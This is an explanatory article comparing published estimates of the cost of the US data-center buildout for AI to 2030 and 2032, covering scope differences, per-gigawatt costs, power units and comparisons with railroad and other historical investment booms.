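# Estimates of the Cost of the US Data-Center Buildout to 2030 and 2032

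## What a buildout estimate counts

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Plans for new ones in the United States began to climb steeply in late 2023, as companies rushed to add computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, banks and consultancies have since estimated the cost of the buildout to 2030 or 2032. Their figures for the United States alone range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion, partly because the estimates cover different costs and different years.

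The largest totals come from *Financing the AI Buildout* by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a Columbia Business School economist, who issued versions in March, September and October. The October figure appears in a critical response by Greenstein (2026), *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, by Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) at the Federal Reserve Board, estimates the value of projects that developers had announced by September 2025, and yearly spending through 2027. Three firms have published totals that include spending outside the United States: the consultancy McKinsey, in *The cost of compute*; the bank Goldman Sachs, in *Tracking Trillions* by Lee and Greenbaum (2026); and the property-services company JLL, in its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*. One of the smallest figures is the Census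 Bureau's count of spending on data-center buildings, which leaves out the servers and racks inside them. Downing (2026) reported it in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*.

| Source | Date | Amount | Years | Place | Assets included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 2025 | $6.7 trillion | To 2030 | World | Land, buildings, power, IT equipment |
| Brandsaas and colleagues | Dec 2025 | Over $1 trillion | Plans on file in Sept 2025 | US | Buildings and equipment |
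| Brandsaas and colleagues | Dec 2025 | $360–930 billion a year | Late 2027 | US | Buildings and equipment |
| JLL | 2026 | Up to $3 trillion | 2026–2030 | World | Real estate, tenants' IT equipment |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | March 2026 | $8.2 trillion | 2025–2032 | US | Buildings, power, IT equipment |
| Lee and Greenbaum | May 2026 | $7.6 trillion | 2026–2031 | World, by implication | Chips and servers, buildings, power |
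| Van Nieuwerburgh | Sept 2026 | $10.3 trillion | 2025–2032 | US | Buildings, power, IT equipment |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Oct 2026 | Nearly $9 trillion | 2025–2032 | US | Buildings, power, IT equipment |
| Downing | Oct 2026 | $85 billion a year | Current pace | US | Buildings only |

Some of these estimates are not predictions. Lee and Greenbaum present theirs as a framework for testing assumptions and say it is not a forecast of future spending. Greenstein wants readers to treat Van Nieuwerburgh's total the same way, as a scenario rather than a forecast. He says a scenario works out what would happen under a set of assumptions, while a forecast attaches probabilities to outcomes after accounting for the effects of prices, bottlenecks and politics.

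### Land, buildings, power and machines

McKinsey's *The data center dividend* breaks down the firm's $6.7 trillion world total. Servers and storage account for about $4.3 trillion, close to two-thirds. Electrical and mechanical equipment, which includes transformers, backup generators and cooling plant, accounts for about $0.8 trillion, labor for $0.6 trillion, power generation for $0.4 trillion, and the shell and site work for $0.3 trillion. Land and network links such as fiber are the smallest parts, at about $0.1 trillion each.

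Cooling and wiring matter more for AI than they did for older data centers. Servers sit in tall cabinets called racks. A rack of conventional servers often draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, and a current AI rack can draw well over 100. That produces more heat than ordinary air cooling can remove, so builders increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips. Many existing buildings cannot take such racks without extensive refitting, so a company that wants AI capacity usually needs a new building as well as new chips.

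The power supply extends well beyond the site. A campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW) around the clock uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average US households. It needs dedicated substations and high-voltage connections, and often upgrades to the transmission network. Estimates differ in which power costs they include. McKinsey includes power plants and transmission lines. The notes to its figures, reprinted in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), give an assumed cost of $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt and exclude local distribution. Lee and Greenbaum also budget for new power. Van Nieuwerburgh lists substations, transmission upgrades and grid connections, but not power plants.

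The IT equipment inside the building consists of accelerators, servers, storage and networking gear. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. One of Nvidia's current systems, the GB300 NVL72, has 72 accelerators in a single rack.

All these purchases are capital spending, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Capex excludes running costs such as electricity bills and salaries. It also differs from the expense a company reports in its accounts, because accountants spread an asset's cost over its life as depreciation. In Lee and Greenbaum's example, a company depreciates a $50,000 accelerator at $10,000 a year for five years. The full $50,000 counts as capex in the year of purchase.

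### Gigawatts of what

The industry measures a data center by the power it draws, in megawatts or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and other overheads. IT load is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Facility power divided by IT load is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE.

Van Nieuwerburgh uses a PUE of 1.2, as do Lee and Greenbaum, so a 200 MW site supports about 167 MW of computing equipment. A GB300 rack needs roughly 142 kW, so the site can power about 1,170 racks, or about 84,000 accelerators. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion is per gigawatt of facility power, which is equivalent to about $49 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Multiplying a capacity in one unit by a price in the other therefore gives an error of about a fifth.

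### The sum behind the totals

Almost every estimate, whatever its method, comes down to this:

*Cumulative spending = capacity added × cost per unit of capacity + replacement spending + money already spent on unfinished projects*

Cumulative spending is the sum of capex over a stated span of years. Capacity added is the number of gigawatts that open within that span. Replacement spending buys new IT equipment for existing capacity. The last term covers work already paid for at sites still under construction when the period ends. Strictly, one should also subtract what owners spent before the period on sites that open during it. This correction is small for US totals that start in 2025, since investment was only about $60 billion a year at the end of 2024, according to Brandsaas and colleagues.

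Van Nieuwerburgh's March figure includes only the capacity term, 200 GW at $41 billion per gigawatt, or $8.2 trillion. The September draft has less capacity, 183 GW by 2032, but a higher total, $10.3 trillion, because it also includes what owners will spend by 2032 on another 118 GW that opens later. At a constant $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW account for $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion or so, more than a quarter of the total, is for the unfinished sites.

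Authors are least consistent in how they count the replacement of old equipment. Lee and Greenbaum put the useful life of AI chips at four to six years, compared with roughly 20 for buildings and 25 or more for power infrastructure. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 1 GW campus holds about $28 billion of IT equipment. If prices held steady, replacing all of it every four years would cost an average of $7 billion a year, and replacing it every six years would cost $4.7 billion a year. MUFG's notes show that McKinsey's total includes new accelerators every four years. Lee and Greenbaum don't need to add replacements separately because they start from forecasts of chip sales, which already include them.

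Van Nieuwerburgh's March calculation, by contrast, leaves out the cost of replacing equipment. This omission matters more over a longer period. The October version assumes that IT equipment lasts six years, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). Machines installed in 2025 would then need replacing in 2031, which falls within an estimate that runs to 2032 but not one that ends in 2030.

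Some estimates leave out certain assets. McKinsey excludes investment by cloud operators and AI developers in areas such as data-center software and automation because it overlaps with their research budgets, and says its total is probably an undercount as a result. Brandsaas and colleagues measure past investment from the national accounts, which leaves out specialized software and the equipment that companies assemble in-house. Lee and Greenbaum assume that existing sites will provide 15 percent of the space needed in 2026, rising to 30 percent in 2031, and assign no cost to that space. About $1.2 trillion of JLL's $3 trillion is the value of the finished real estate, which may differ from the cost of constructing it. The remaining $1 trillion to $2 trillion is what tenants will spend on IT equipment.

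### What headlines run together

**World and US totals.** McKinsey expects more than 40 percent of its $6.7 trillion, or at least $2.7 trillion, to be spent in the United States. That is about a quarter of Van Nieuwerburgh's September figure for the same country, though over a shorter period. Lee and Greenbaum name no region, but they build on forecasts of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nvidia sells worldwide, so their figure is best read as a world total. Other estimates cover particular buyers, regardless of country. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that meeting the hyperscalers' additional computing needs will take $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in many counts, Oracle.

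**AI and all data centers.** Of McKinsey's $6.7 trillion, $5.2 trillion is for AI and $1.5 trillion for traditional computing. The article's subtitle rounds the total up to $7 trillion. Its range of scenarios, $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion, covers only AI, so it does not apply to the $6.7 trillion total. Brandsaas and colleagues cover data centers of every kind. Van Nieuwerburgh counts planned US data centers in general but prices every gigawatt as part of an AI training campus, whatever the data center is eventually used for.

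**Annual and cumulative spending.** Lee and Greenbaum's $7.6 trillion is a six-year total, with annual spending rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion averages about $1.3 trillion a year over eight years, or 3.63 percent of GDP. Official statistics often express one month or quarter at an annual rate, as if the same pace held for a year. The $370 billion that Brandsaas and colleagues projected for the second quarter of 2026 is such a rate, equal to about $92 billion in that quarter. The $85 billion in Downing's report is also an annual rate, and the total for a calendar year could be well below it when spending is rising fast.

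A buildout estimate can count money that has been announced, committed or spent. The same site can produce one dollar figure when a developer announces it, another when a tenant signs a lease, and a third when someone pays the contractors. Brandsaas and colleagues found more than $1 trillion of US projects still in planning in September 2025. In their average simulation, actual investment was running at about $180 billion a year by the end of that year. Developers had historically abandoned about a third of the projects they planned.

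Commitments sit between the two. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts $1.3 trillion of lease contracts signed in 2026 by mid-October. A summary of the September draft on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国砸10万亿美元梭哈AI？* (2026), puts the large cloud companies' off-balance-sheet leases and purchase commitments at $2.4 trillion. Neither number can simply be added to a capex total, because a developer's spending on a building and the tenant's later rent pay for the same building, and the rent may continue for years after 2032. The closest figure for money already spent is the five hyperscalers' combined capex, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at more than $400 billion in 2025. That figure is company-wide, so it includes spending abroad and spending unrelated to AI.

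### Ending in 2030 or in 2032

A two-year difference in the end date can change a total by far more than two years' worth of construction, because the most expensive items are installed last. For example, a 1 GW campus that opens at the end of 2031 might cost $41 billion. The owner would spend $13 billion of that on the building and its power supply, spread evenly over 2029, 2030 and 2031, and the other $28 billion on IT equipment, all in 2031.

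By the end of 2030, the owner has paid two-thirds of the $13 billion and none of the $28 billion. The campus therefore adds about $8.7 billion to a total that ends in 2030, as spending on an unfinished project. It adds the full $41 billion to a total that ends in 2032, as completed capacity. An estimate to 2030 that counted only finished sites would leave the campus out.

The answer also depends on the assumed timing of the spending. According to the Census Bureau, builders of very large projects that last more than three years typically put in about half the value in the first year and 90 percent by the end of the second. If the $13 billion followed that pattern, the campus would add $11.7 billion to the 2030 total. Brandsaas and colleagues spread a project's whole cost, equipment included, evenly over the construction period, as a compromise between construction, which comes early, and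 equipment, which comes late. That method would count $27.3 billion of the campus's cost by the end of 2030, three times the original answer.

Delay has a similar effect. If the campus slips by two years, it adds nothing to the 2030 total and only $8.7 billion to the 2032 total, though its owner still plans to spend $41 billion. Thirty such campuses on the original schedule would add about $260 billion to an estimate that ends in 2030 and $1.23 trillion to one that ends in 2032.

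## Estimates from counting planned projects

Companies propose most data centers years before they open them. They buy land, ask utilities for power and apply for permits, and commercial trackers keep lists of their plans. Van Nieuwerburgh's totals start from such a list, and so do those of Brandsaas and colleagues. It takes five steps to turn the list into a sum of money:

1. List the projects that developers have planned or begun, with the power each will draw.
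2. Remove the share that developers will probably cancel, and shrink the projects they will probably scale back.
3. Give each remaining project an opening date.
4. Multiply its capacity by a cost per gigawatt.
5. Spread that cost over the years of construction, and add up whatever falls within the period.

The method works best for the next two or three years, because large sites take about that long to build and most of those that will open soon are already on the list. For 2031 and 2032 it can overestimate spending, because many listed projects are speculative, or underestimate it, because some campuses that will open in those years have not been proposed yet. Some forecasters stop earlier, such as Industrial Info Resources, a market-intelligence firm that projects data-center spending by state over three years. Henderson (2026), *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*,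 reports the firm's projections as $638 billion in Texas, $249 billion in Virginia, $169 billion in Ohio and $160 billion in Georgia, or about $1.2 trillion in those four states alone.

### March: 200 gigawatts at one price

Van Nieuwerburgh skipped most of these steps in his March version. He took his capacity figures from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US Energy Department laboratory known until late 2025 as the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The laboratory combines commercial sources, such as the data-center directory Baxtel, with data on transmission lines and fiber networks. It maps capacity that exists, is under construction or is planned. On that basis, he wrote that US capacity could grow by "as much as" 200 GW over 2026–2032. About 50 GW was already installed, and another 36 GW was under construction.

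The $8.2 trillion total is based on 200 GW of capacity, an upper limit with no stated discount for cancelled projects, which raises the estimate. The estimate also makes two simplifications that lower the total. It keeps the price per gigawatt constant until 2032 and counts no spending on sites still unfinished at the end of that year.

Van Nieuwerburgh also spread the cost over eight years, 2025 to 2032, although the 200 GW opens over seven. That gave an average of 2.8 percent of GDP a year. Over seven years, the average would be about 3.1 percent.

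### September: a longer list with a discount

By September Van Nieuwerburgh had a fuller model, which he presented at a Brookings Institution conference. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that, in this model, developers complete 182.8 GW from 2025 through 2032, complete another 117.2 GW after that (118 GW in the text of the paper), and never complete 226.9 GW. The whole list therefore totals about 527 GW, of which about 35% opens by 2032, 22% opens later and 43% never opens.

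The discount is heavier than the historical abandonment rate of about a third that Brandsaas and colleagues found, although they counted projects and Van Nieuwerburgh counts gigawatts. Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, reports that Van Nieuwerburgh called the 183 GW a conservative estimate when he briefed reporters. It is conservative relative to the list, but it would still be a very large expansion of what exists. Schneider puts installed capacity at about 57 GW, so the country would have to add an average of 40 percent of its current capacity each year. By Van Nieuwerburgh's conversion of 170,000 households per 200 MW, 183 GW running around the clock would use as much electricity as 156 million average households, which is more than the United States has.

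Van Nieuwerburgh's March and September capacities are similar, but he calculated them differently. If he had applied September's 35 percent to March's 200 GW, only about 70 GW would have opened by 2032. The September figure is close to the March one because the projects on the September list total more than two and a half times March's 200 GW. The agreement between the two figures is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

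### Where the other $2.8 trillion comes from

The September total is $2.8 trillion higher than the $7.5 trillion for completed capacity. Sites that open after 2032 account for only part of the difference, because the price per gigawatt also rises. In an October interview for a Brookings podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh said he assumes a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt in 2025 that rises by 4 percent a year, which brings it to about $54 billion in 2032. The interview appears in Chinese in 许's article *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

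Brookings fellow Aaron Klein, who interviewed Van Nieuwerburgh, asked why data centers don't get cheaper as computing does. Van Nieuwerburgh answered that he measures data centers by power, not computation. Better chips do more work per watt, but a rack of the newest chips can still cost more than the rack it replaces. He also expects cheaper computing to increase demand, as companies train larger models and people ask them more questions. This is a reason to doubt that prices per gigawatt will fall, but the 4 percent rise is still an assumption.

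The split between rising prices and unfinished sites depends on when sites open and when their owners pay. The table below compares four schedules. In all of them, 183 GW opens by 2032, the later 118 GW opens evenly from 2033 to 2035, and prices rise by 4 percent a year. Openings through 2032 either stay at 23 GW a year or rise from 5 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2032. Owners spread the cost of buildings and power evenly over three years, and either buy all the machines in the third year or spread that cost evenly too. These schedules are illustrative, and Van Nieuwerburgh's own may differ from all four.

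| Openings to 2032 | Payment for machines | Sites open by 2032 | Sites opening later | Total, 2025–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | In the last year | $8.3 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $8.9 trillion |
| Level | Over three years | $7.4 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| Rising | In the last year | $8.8 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| Rising | Over three years | $8.4 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $10.5 trillion |

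The last row comes closest to Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion. It starts from the same $7.5 trillion. Price rises add $1.2 trillion to the cost of sites that open by 2032, and sites that open later add $2.1 trillion, including $0.5 trillion from price rises. About $0.3 trillion is excluded because owners spent it before 2025. On this schedule, rising prices add roughly $1.7 trillion in total, about the same as the $1.6 trillion that unfinished sites add before price rises.

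Van Nieuwerburgh's total probably excludes replacement spending. In his abstract, he attributes the investment only to the 183 GW and to projects completed later. The last row of the table also reaches his total without replacements.

His model does use the life of the equipment, but to calculate how much revenue the finished data centers need. To earn a 10 percent return, the owner of a machine that lasts six years needs about 23 cents of operating cash flow a year for each dollar the machine cost, or about 40 cents if it lasts three years. EconoTimes reports that cutting the life from six years to three raises the revenue requirement in the October version from $3.55 trillion a year to $5.7 trillion.

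Replacing the machines from 2025 and 2026 after six years would add $0.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion. The low end applies if openings rise over time, and the high end applies if they are level.

### October: more capacity for less money

Van Nieuwerburgh reissued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research on October 5. On October 22, EconoTimes described an updated scenario with 188 GW in operation by 2032 and a total cost of nearly $9 trillion. The updated scenario has 5 GW more than the earlier one, which should have added about $0.2 trillion, but the total fell by at least $1.3 trillion. Some other change must therefore have removed about $1.5 trillion.

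The most likely explanation is that Van Nieuwerburgh stopped counting money spent by 2032 on sites that open after that year. EconoTimes reports that the scenario "leaves later proposals out", which may mean this or only that it omits projects nobody has proposed yet. The amounts fit the first reading fairly well, since 188 GW costs $8.7 trillion or $9.1 trillion on the table's rising schedules without any spending on later sites.

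The revenue requirement in both versions covers only capacity completed by 2032, so leaving out the later sites should not affect it. Yet it fell from $3.725 trillion to $3.55 trillion while capacity rose, a drop of about 7 percent per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh must also have changed the price path, the opening dates or how he calculates the return.

Most people still quote the September total. It appears in the description of Brookings' podcast *The $10 trillion question* (2026) and in EconoTimes' November article. Barber (2026), in *America's Next Great Buildout*, notes that another version of the paper gives a total nearer $9 trillion and takes the gap as a sign of how uncertain such projections are. But much of the gap probably comes from what Van Nieuwerburgh chose to count. That choice alone could produce a gap this large, even between analysts who agreed on every site, opening date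 and price.

### How far the total can move

Uncertainty about what developers will actually build, and at what price, is larger. The $10.5 trillion total in the last row of the table assumes that prices rise by 4 percent a year. The total falls to $8.8 trillion if prices stay flat and climbs to $12.5 trillion if they rise by 8 percent a year. If every site opens a year late, the total is $8.9 trillion, even if developers cancel nothing. Moving another 5 percent of the original list, about 26 GW, from "open by 2032" to "never" lowers the $10.5 trillion total by $1.2 trillion.

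None of these changes is extreme. Flat prices, a year's delay and the extra cancellations together lower the total to about $6.4 trillion. Totals of this kind are accurate to within a few trillion dollars at best, so the decimal in $10.3 trillion is meaningless.

Brandsaas and colleagues also worked from projects, so their projections can be used to check the early years of the schedule in the last row. That schedule has owners spending about $650 billion in 2026 and $900 billion in 2027. Brandsaas and colleagues projected an annual rate of $370 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and a range of $360 billion to $930 billion for late 2027. To reach $10.3 trillion, spending must run near or above the top of their range, or start lower and rise more steeply after 2027. The steeper path would put more of the spending in the years for which a project list is least reliable.

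Van Nieuwerburgh himself expects developers to build too much. He told reporters that they are so eager to build that higher interest rates will not deter many of them, but that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply" (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). He expects prices to collapse when that happens, as they do in other real-estate cycles, but he gave no date. A collapse around 2030 would come in the years with the most spending under a rising schedule, and developers would then cancel or postpone much more than the list's average suggests.

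### The share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh's September total averages 3.63 percent of GDP a year, up from 2.8 percent in March, almost entirely because the dollar total is larger. In March he assumed that GDP would grow by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. He said in a published interview that the September total comes to about 3.5 percent of GDP on that assumption. The central figure of 3.63 percent implies nominal growth of roughly 4 percent a year.

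Faster growth would not lower the share much. Van Nieuwerburgh also considered a case where AI raises productivity so strongly that the economy grows by 4 percent a year after inflation. The share then reportedly falls to about 3 percent. That figure appears to be rounded down, since the calculation gives about 3.3 percent with 3 percent inflation.

He is right that the result is not very sensitive to growth, since an extra percentage point of growth adds only about 4 percent to the combined GDP of the eight years. The spending total matters far more. On September's growth assumption, the October figure of nearly $9 trillion would be about 3.2 percent of GDP, and the $6.4 trillion case would be about 2.3 percent.

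### Railroads, highways and telecoms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the buildout with earlier American investment booms by share of GDP. He revised both the AI figure and the historical figures between March and September. The later figures in the table come from EconoTimes and the interview.

| Boom | March version, share of GDP a year | September version, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Not included | 0.66% |
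| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | About 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | About 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI data centers, 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |

Between March and September, the electrification figure fell by more than half and the highway figure by about a third. The telecom figure rose by more than a third although the years did not change, so Van Nieuwerburgh must have counted different spending or used different data. Highways ranked second among the historical booms in March and telecoms ranked last, but by September the two were level and electrification was below canals.

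AI data centers rank first in both versions. The AI figure was about a sixth above the railroad figure in March and 62 percent above it in September. Using the October total, it would be a little over 40 percent above. Brown writes that Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters the buildout is 50 percent larger than the railroads. Henderson rounds the difference up to "almost twice".

The railroad figure covers construction but, as Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in the interview, leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. He gave Henderson the underlying sum, $4.3 billion between 1870 and 1890, or about $173 billion in today's dollars. The AI figure includes the machines inside the buildings, which make up about two-thirds of the cost, so the comparison makes AI look larger. Counting only buildings and power supply would reduce AI's 3.63 percent to about 1.2 percent, roughly half the railroad figure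 and close to the figures for highways and telecoms.

Adding trains to the railroad figure would be fairer than removing computers from the AI figure, because railroads and data centers are useless without their equipment. The railroad total would match the September figure if locomotives and rolling stock had cost 62 percent as much as construction, and the October figure if they had cost a little over 40 percent as much.

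The railroad figure is also an average over about two decades, slumps included, whereas the AI figure covers eight years of projected expansion. Van Nieuwerburgh said railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years, which is more than his September average for AI. He also warned that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis and that he was not aiming for false precision. The comparison supports his broader point that a buildout near the size he projects would rank among the largest in American history. Whether it would be the largest depends on how much of the project list developers build and how railroad investment is counted.

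## What one gigawatt costs

To convert gigawatts into dollars, forecasters need a cost per gigawatt, which they usually estimate from the cost of one typical site. Van Nieuwerburgh priced a 200 MW campus that trains AI models on Nvidia's GB300 racks. Five such campuses would together draw one gigawatt and cost $41 billion.

| Item | 200 MW campus | Per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
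| Substations, transmission upgrades, grid connection | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Accelerator racks | about $4.7 billion | about $23.5 billion |
| Other IT equipment | about $0.9 billion | about $4.5 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

The facility cost is a construction price of $11 million per megawatt, multiplied by 200 megawatts. The $0.4 billion for power is a rough allowance. Van Nieuwerburgh kept the $8.2 billion total in all three versions of his estimate, but he changed how he calculated the largest component.

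### Two routes to $5.6 billion

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that 70 percent of the campus's power, or 140 MW, would go to accelerators used for training, and that equipping each of those megawatts would cost $40 million. On those assumptions, the equipment would cost $5.6 billion.

In September he started with the number of racks the campus could power. Its 166.7 MW of IT load is enough for about 1,170 racks drawing 142 kW each. At $4 million apiece, they cost $4.7 billion. The other $0.9 billion covers the remaining IT costs, which he had listed in March as networking, storage, control nodes and rack integration.

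Both methods give $5.6 billion, but from different inputs. The September figures work out to $33.6 million per megawatt of IT load, 16 percent less than the March price. The machines also use 83 percent of the site's power instead of 70 percent, and the two changes cancel out. The campus would have come to $46 billion per gigawatt if he had changed only the power share, and about $37 billion if he had changed only the price.

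The match therefore shows that $5.6 billion is reasonable under more than one set of assumptions, but it is not independent confirmation, because the same economist chose both sets. The $0.9 billion for other equipment could also be half or twice as large without looking obviously wrong.

The September figure appears a little high because Van Nieuwerburgh fills the whole 166.7 MW with accelerator racks, leaving no power for the networking and storage he includes in the cost. The research group Epoch AI, in its *Methodology* for estimating the size and cost of large data centers, adds 14 percent to the servers' power for other IT equipment. If the 142 kW covers only the rack, the same allowance would cut the number of racks to about 1,030 and the price to about $38 billion per gigawatt.

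### Converting between facility power and IT load

Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is the price per gigawatt of facility power, but other analysts price a gigawatt of IT load. Multiplying his figure by the PUE makes it comparable with theirs, at about $49 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Dividing their figures by the PUE gives prices per gigawatt of facility power.

The relevant PUE is the ratio between the two capacities, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE. Companies usually report an annual average, which tends to be lower because cooling plant has to be large enough for the hottest days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence.

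The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, have 15.1 GW of IT load and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. That ratio partly reflects Epoch AI's default assumptions, but it suggests that 1.2 is on the low side for the industry. At 1.3, Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would hold 154 MW of computing equipment. His price would fall to about $39 billion per gigawatt of facility power and rise to about $50 billion per gigawatt of IT load.

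Construction costs raise the same problem. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, an explainer for investors, notes that the industry usually quotes them per megawatt of IT load, but Van Nieuwerburgh multiplies his $11 million per megawatt by facility power. If that figure is per megawatt of IT load, the building would cost $1.8 billion instead of $2.2 billion, and his price per gigawatt would be about $1.8 billion too high.

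A change of unit can also look like a change in price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch's current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of total IT power, which includes another 14 percent for other IT equipment. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so the price has probably barely changed. Both figures come to roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

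### Other costings of the same gigawatt

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that one Nvidia GB200 rack, the model before the GB300, costs $4.5 million, including the facilities needed to house and run it. The rack itself costs $3 million, electrical systems $530,000, cooling $380,000, the building $240,000, land $120,000 and other items $240,000. They averaged estimates from several sources and adjusted the older ones for liquid cooling and high power density.

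Their table gives costs per rack, so calculating the cost per gigawatt requires a rack's power draw. A GB200 rack draws 120 kW, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*. At $4.5 million per rack, that is $37.5 billion per gigawatt of IT load, almost the same as Epoch AI's $38 billion.

This agreement is better evidence than the match between Van Nieuwerburgh's two calculations. Carpinelli and colleagues relied on property firms and trade publications. In a related model of a 1 GW site, Epoch AI took server and network costs from SemiAnalysis, building costs from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, and substation costs from a grid operator's price guide. The only obvious overlap is the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which Epoch AI used for land, one of the smallest items. But both estimates are based on GB200 racks, so both could be too low for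 newer machines.

JLL's outlook puts the cost of fitting out a data center with AI equipment at up to $25 million per megawatt. Groww puts construction at $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026. Together, the two costs come to up to about $36 billion per gigawatt of IT load.

The brokerage Bernstein estimated a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein priced a GB200 rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At that price, $35 billion pays for about 5,900 racks, or one for every 169 kW. A rack draws much less than that, so Bernstein's gigawatt almost certainly refers to facility power.

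The table puts these costings on both bases, using a PUE of 1.2 throughout.

| Costing | Buildings and power | IT equipment | Total per GW of facility power | Total per GW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $13 billion | $28 billion | $41 billion | $49 billion |
| Bernstein | $15 billion | $20 billion | $35 billion | $42 billion |
| Epoch AI | $10 billion | $22 billion | $32 billion | $38 billion |
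| Carpinelli and colleagues | $10 billion | $21 billion | $31 billion | $38 billion |
| JLL and Groww | $9 billion | Up to $21 billion | Up to $30 billion | Up to $36 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh's total is the highest, mostly because he allows $28 billion for IT equipment per gigawatt of facility power, while the others allow $20 billion to $22 billion. His estimate for IT equipment is $8.6 million higher per megawatt of IT load than that of Carpinelli and colleagues. About $3.2 million of that comes from pricier racks and $5.4 million from other equipment, which has no line of its own in their table. But Epoch AI's figure includes networking and is still well below his. The newer rack explains part of the difference, and a generous allowance for other equipment may explain the rest.

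Some estimates fall outside the table's range. Nvidia gave $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt on a 2025 earnings call, and Bernstein thought the company was probably looking ahead to more expensive generations of its chips. At the low end, Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* puts an AI data center at $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, including $8 million to $14 million for the shell. That leaves $13 million to $17 million for GPUs and servers, about half of what Van Nieuwerburgh allows. Costs that low fit a site with older machines, or one where accelerators fill only part of the space.

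A fair cost range for a US campus fitted with 2025 equipment is $30 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Van Nieuwerburgh's price is at the top of that range.

### Campuses with a published price

Developers often announce what a campus will cost, and three of the largest give a partial check on these figures.

| Campus | Announced cost | Planned capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
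| Abilene, Texas | $15 billion | 1.2 GW | $12.5 billion |
| Saline Township, Michigan | $16 billion | More than 1 GW | Under $16 billion |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | About $30 billion | About 2 GW | $15 billion |

The Abilene figures come from CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. OpenAI uses the site, which will have eight buildings. Epoch AI compared six sources on the site's power supply and settled on 147 MW of facility power per building. The total for eight buildings is just under 1.2 GW, so the announced capacity is measured in facility power, as in Van Nieuwerburgh.

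At his prices, 1.2 GW of IT equipment would cost about $34 billion, more than twice the $15 billion announced for the whole Abilene project. The announced total must therefore exclude most or all of the IT equipment and cover mainly the building and its power supply. It works out to $12.5 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion he allows for the building and power supply.

The Michigan campus is for Oracle and will also serve OpenAI. w.media's *Michigan's "The Barn" Oracle data center campus finalizes US$ 16 billion funding* (2026) describes three single-story buildings. The developer is paying with its own and Blackstone's equity and with long-term, fixed-rate debt, according to Reuters' *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (2026). Long-term debt is better suited to buildings than to machines that last a few years, so the $16 billion probably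 leaves out the chips too.

Hyperion is a Meta data-center campus, and the figures are Van Nieuwerburgh's own. He notes that hyperscalers largely pay for IT equipment with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply.

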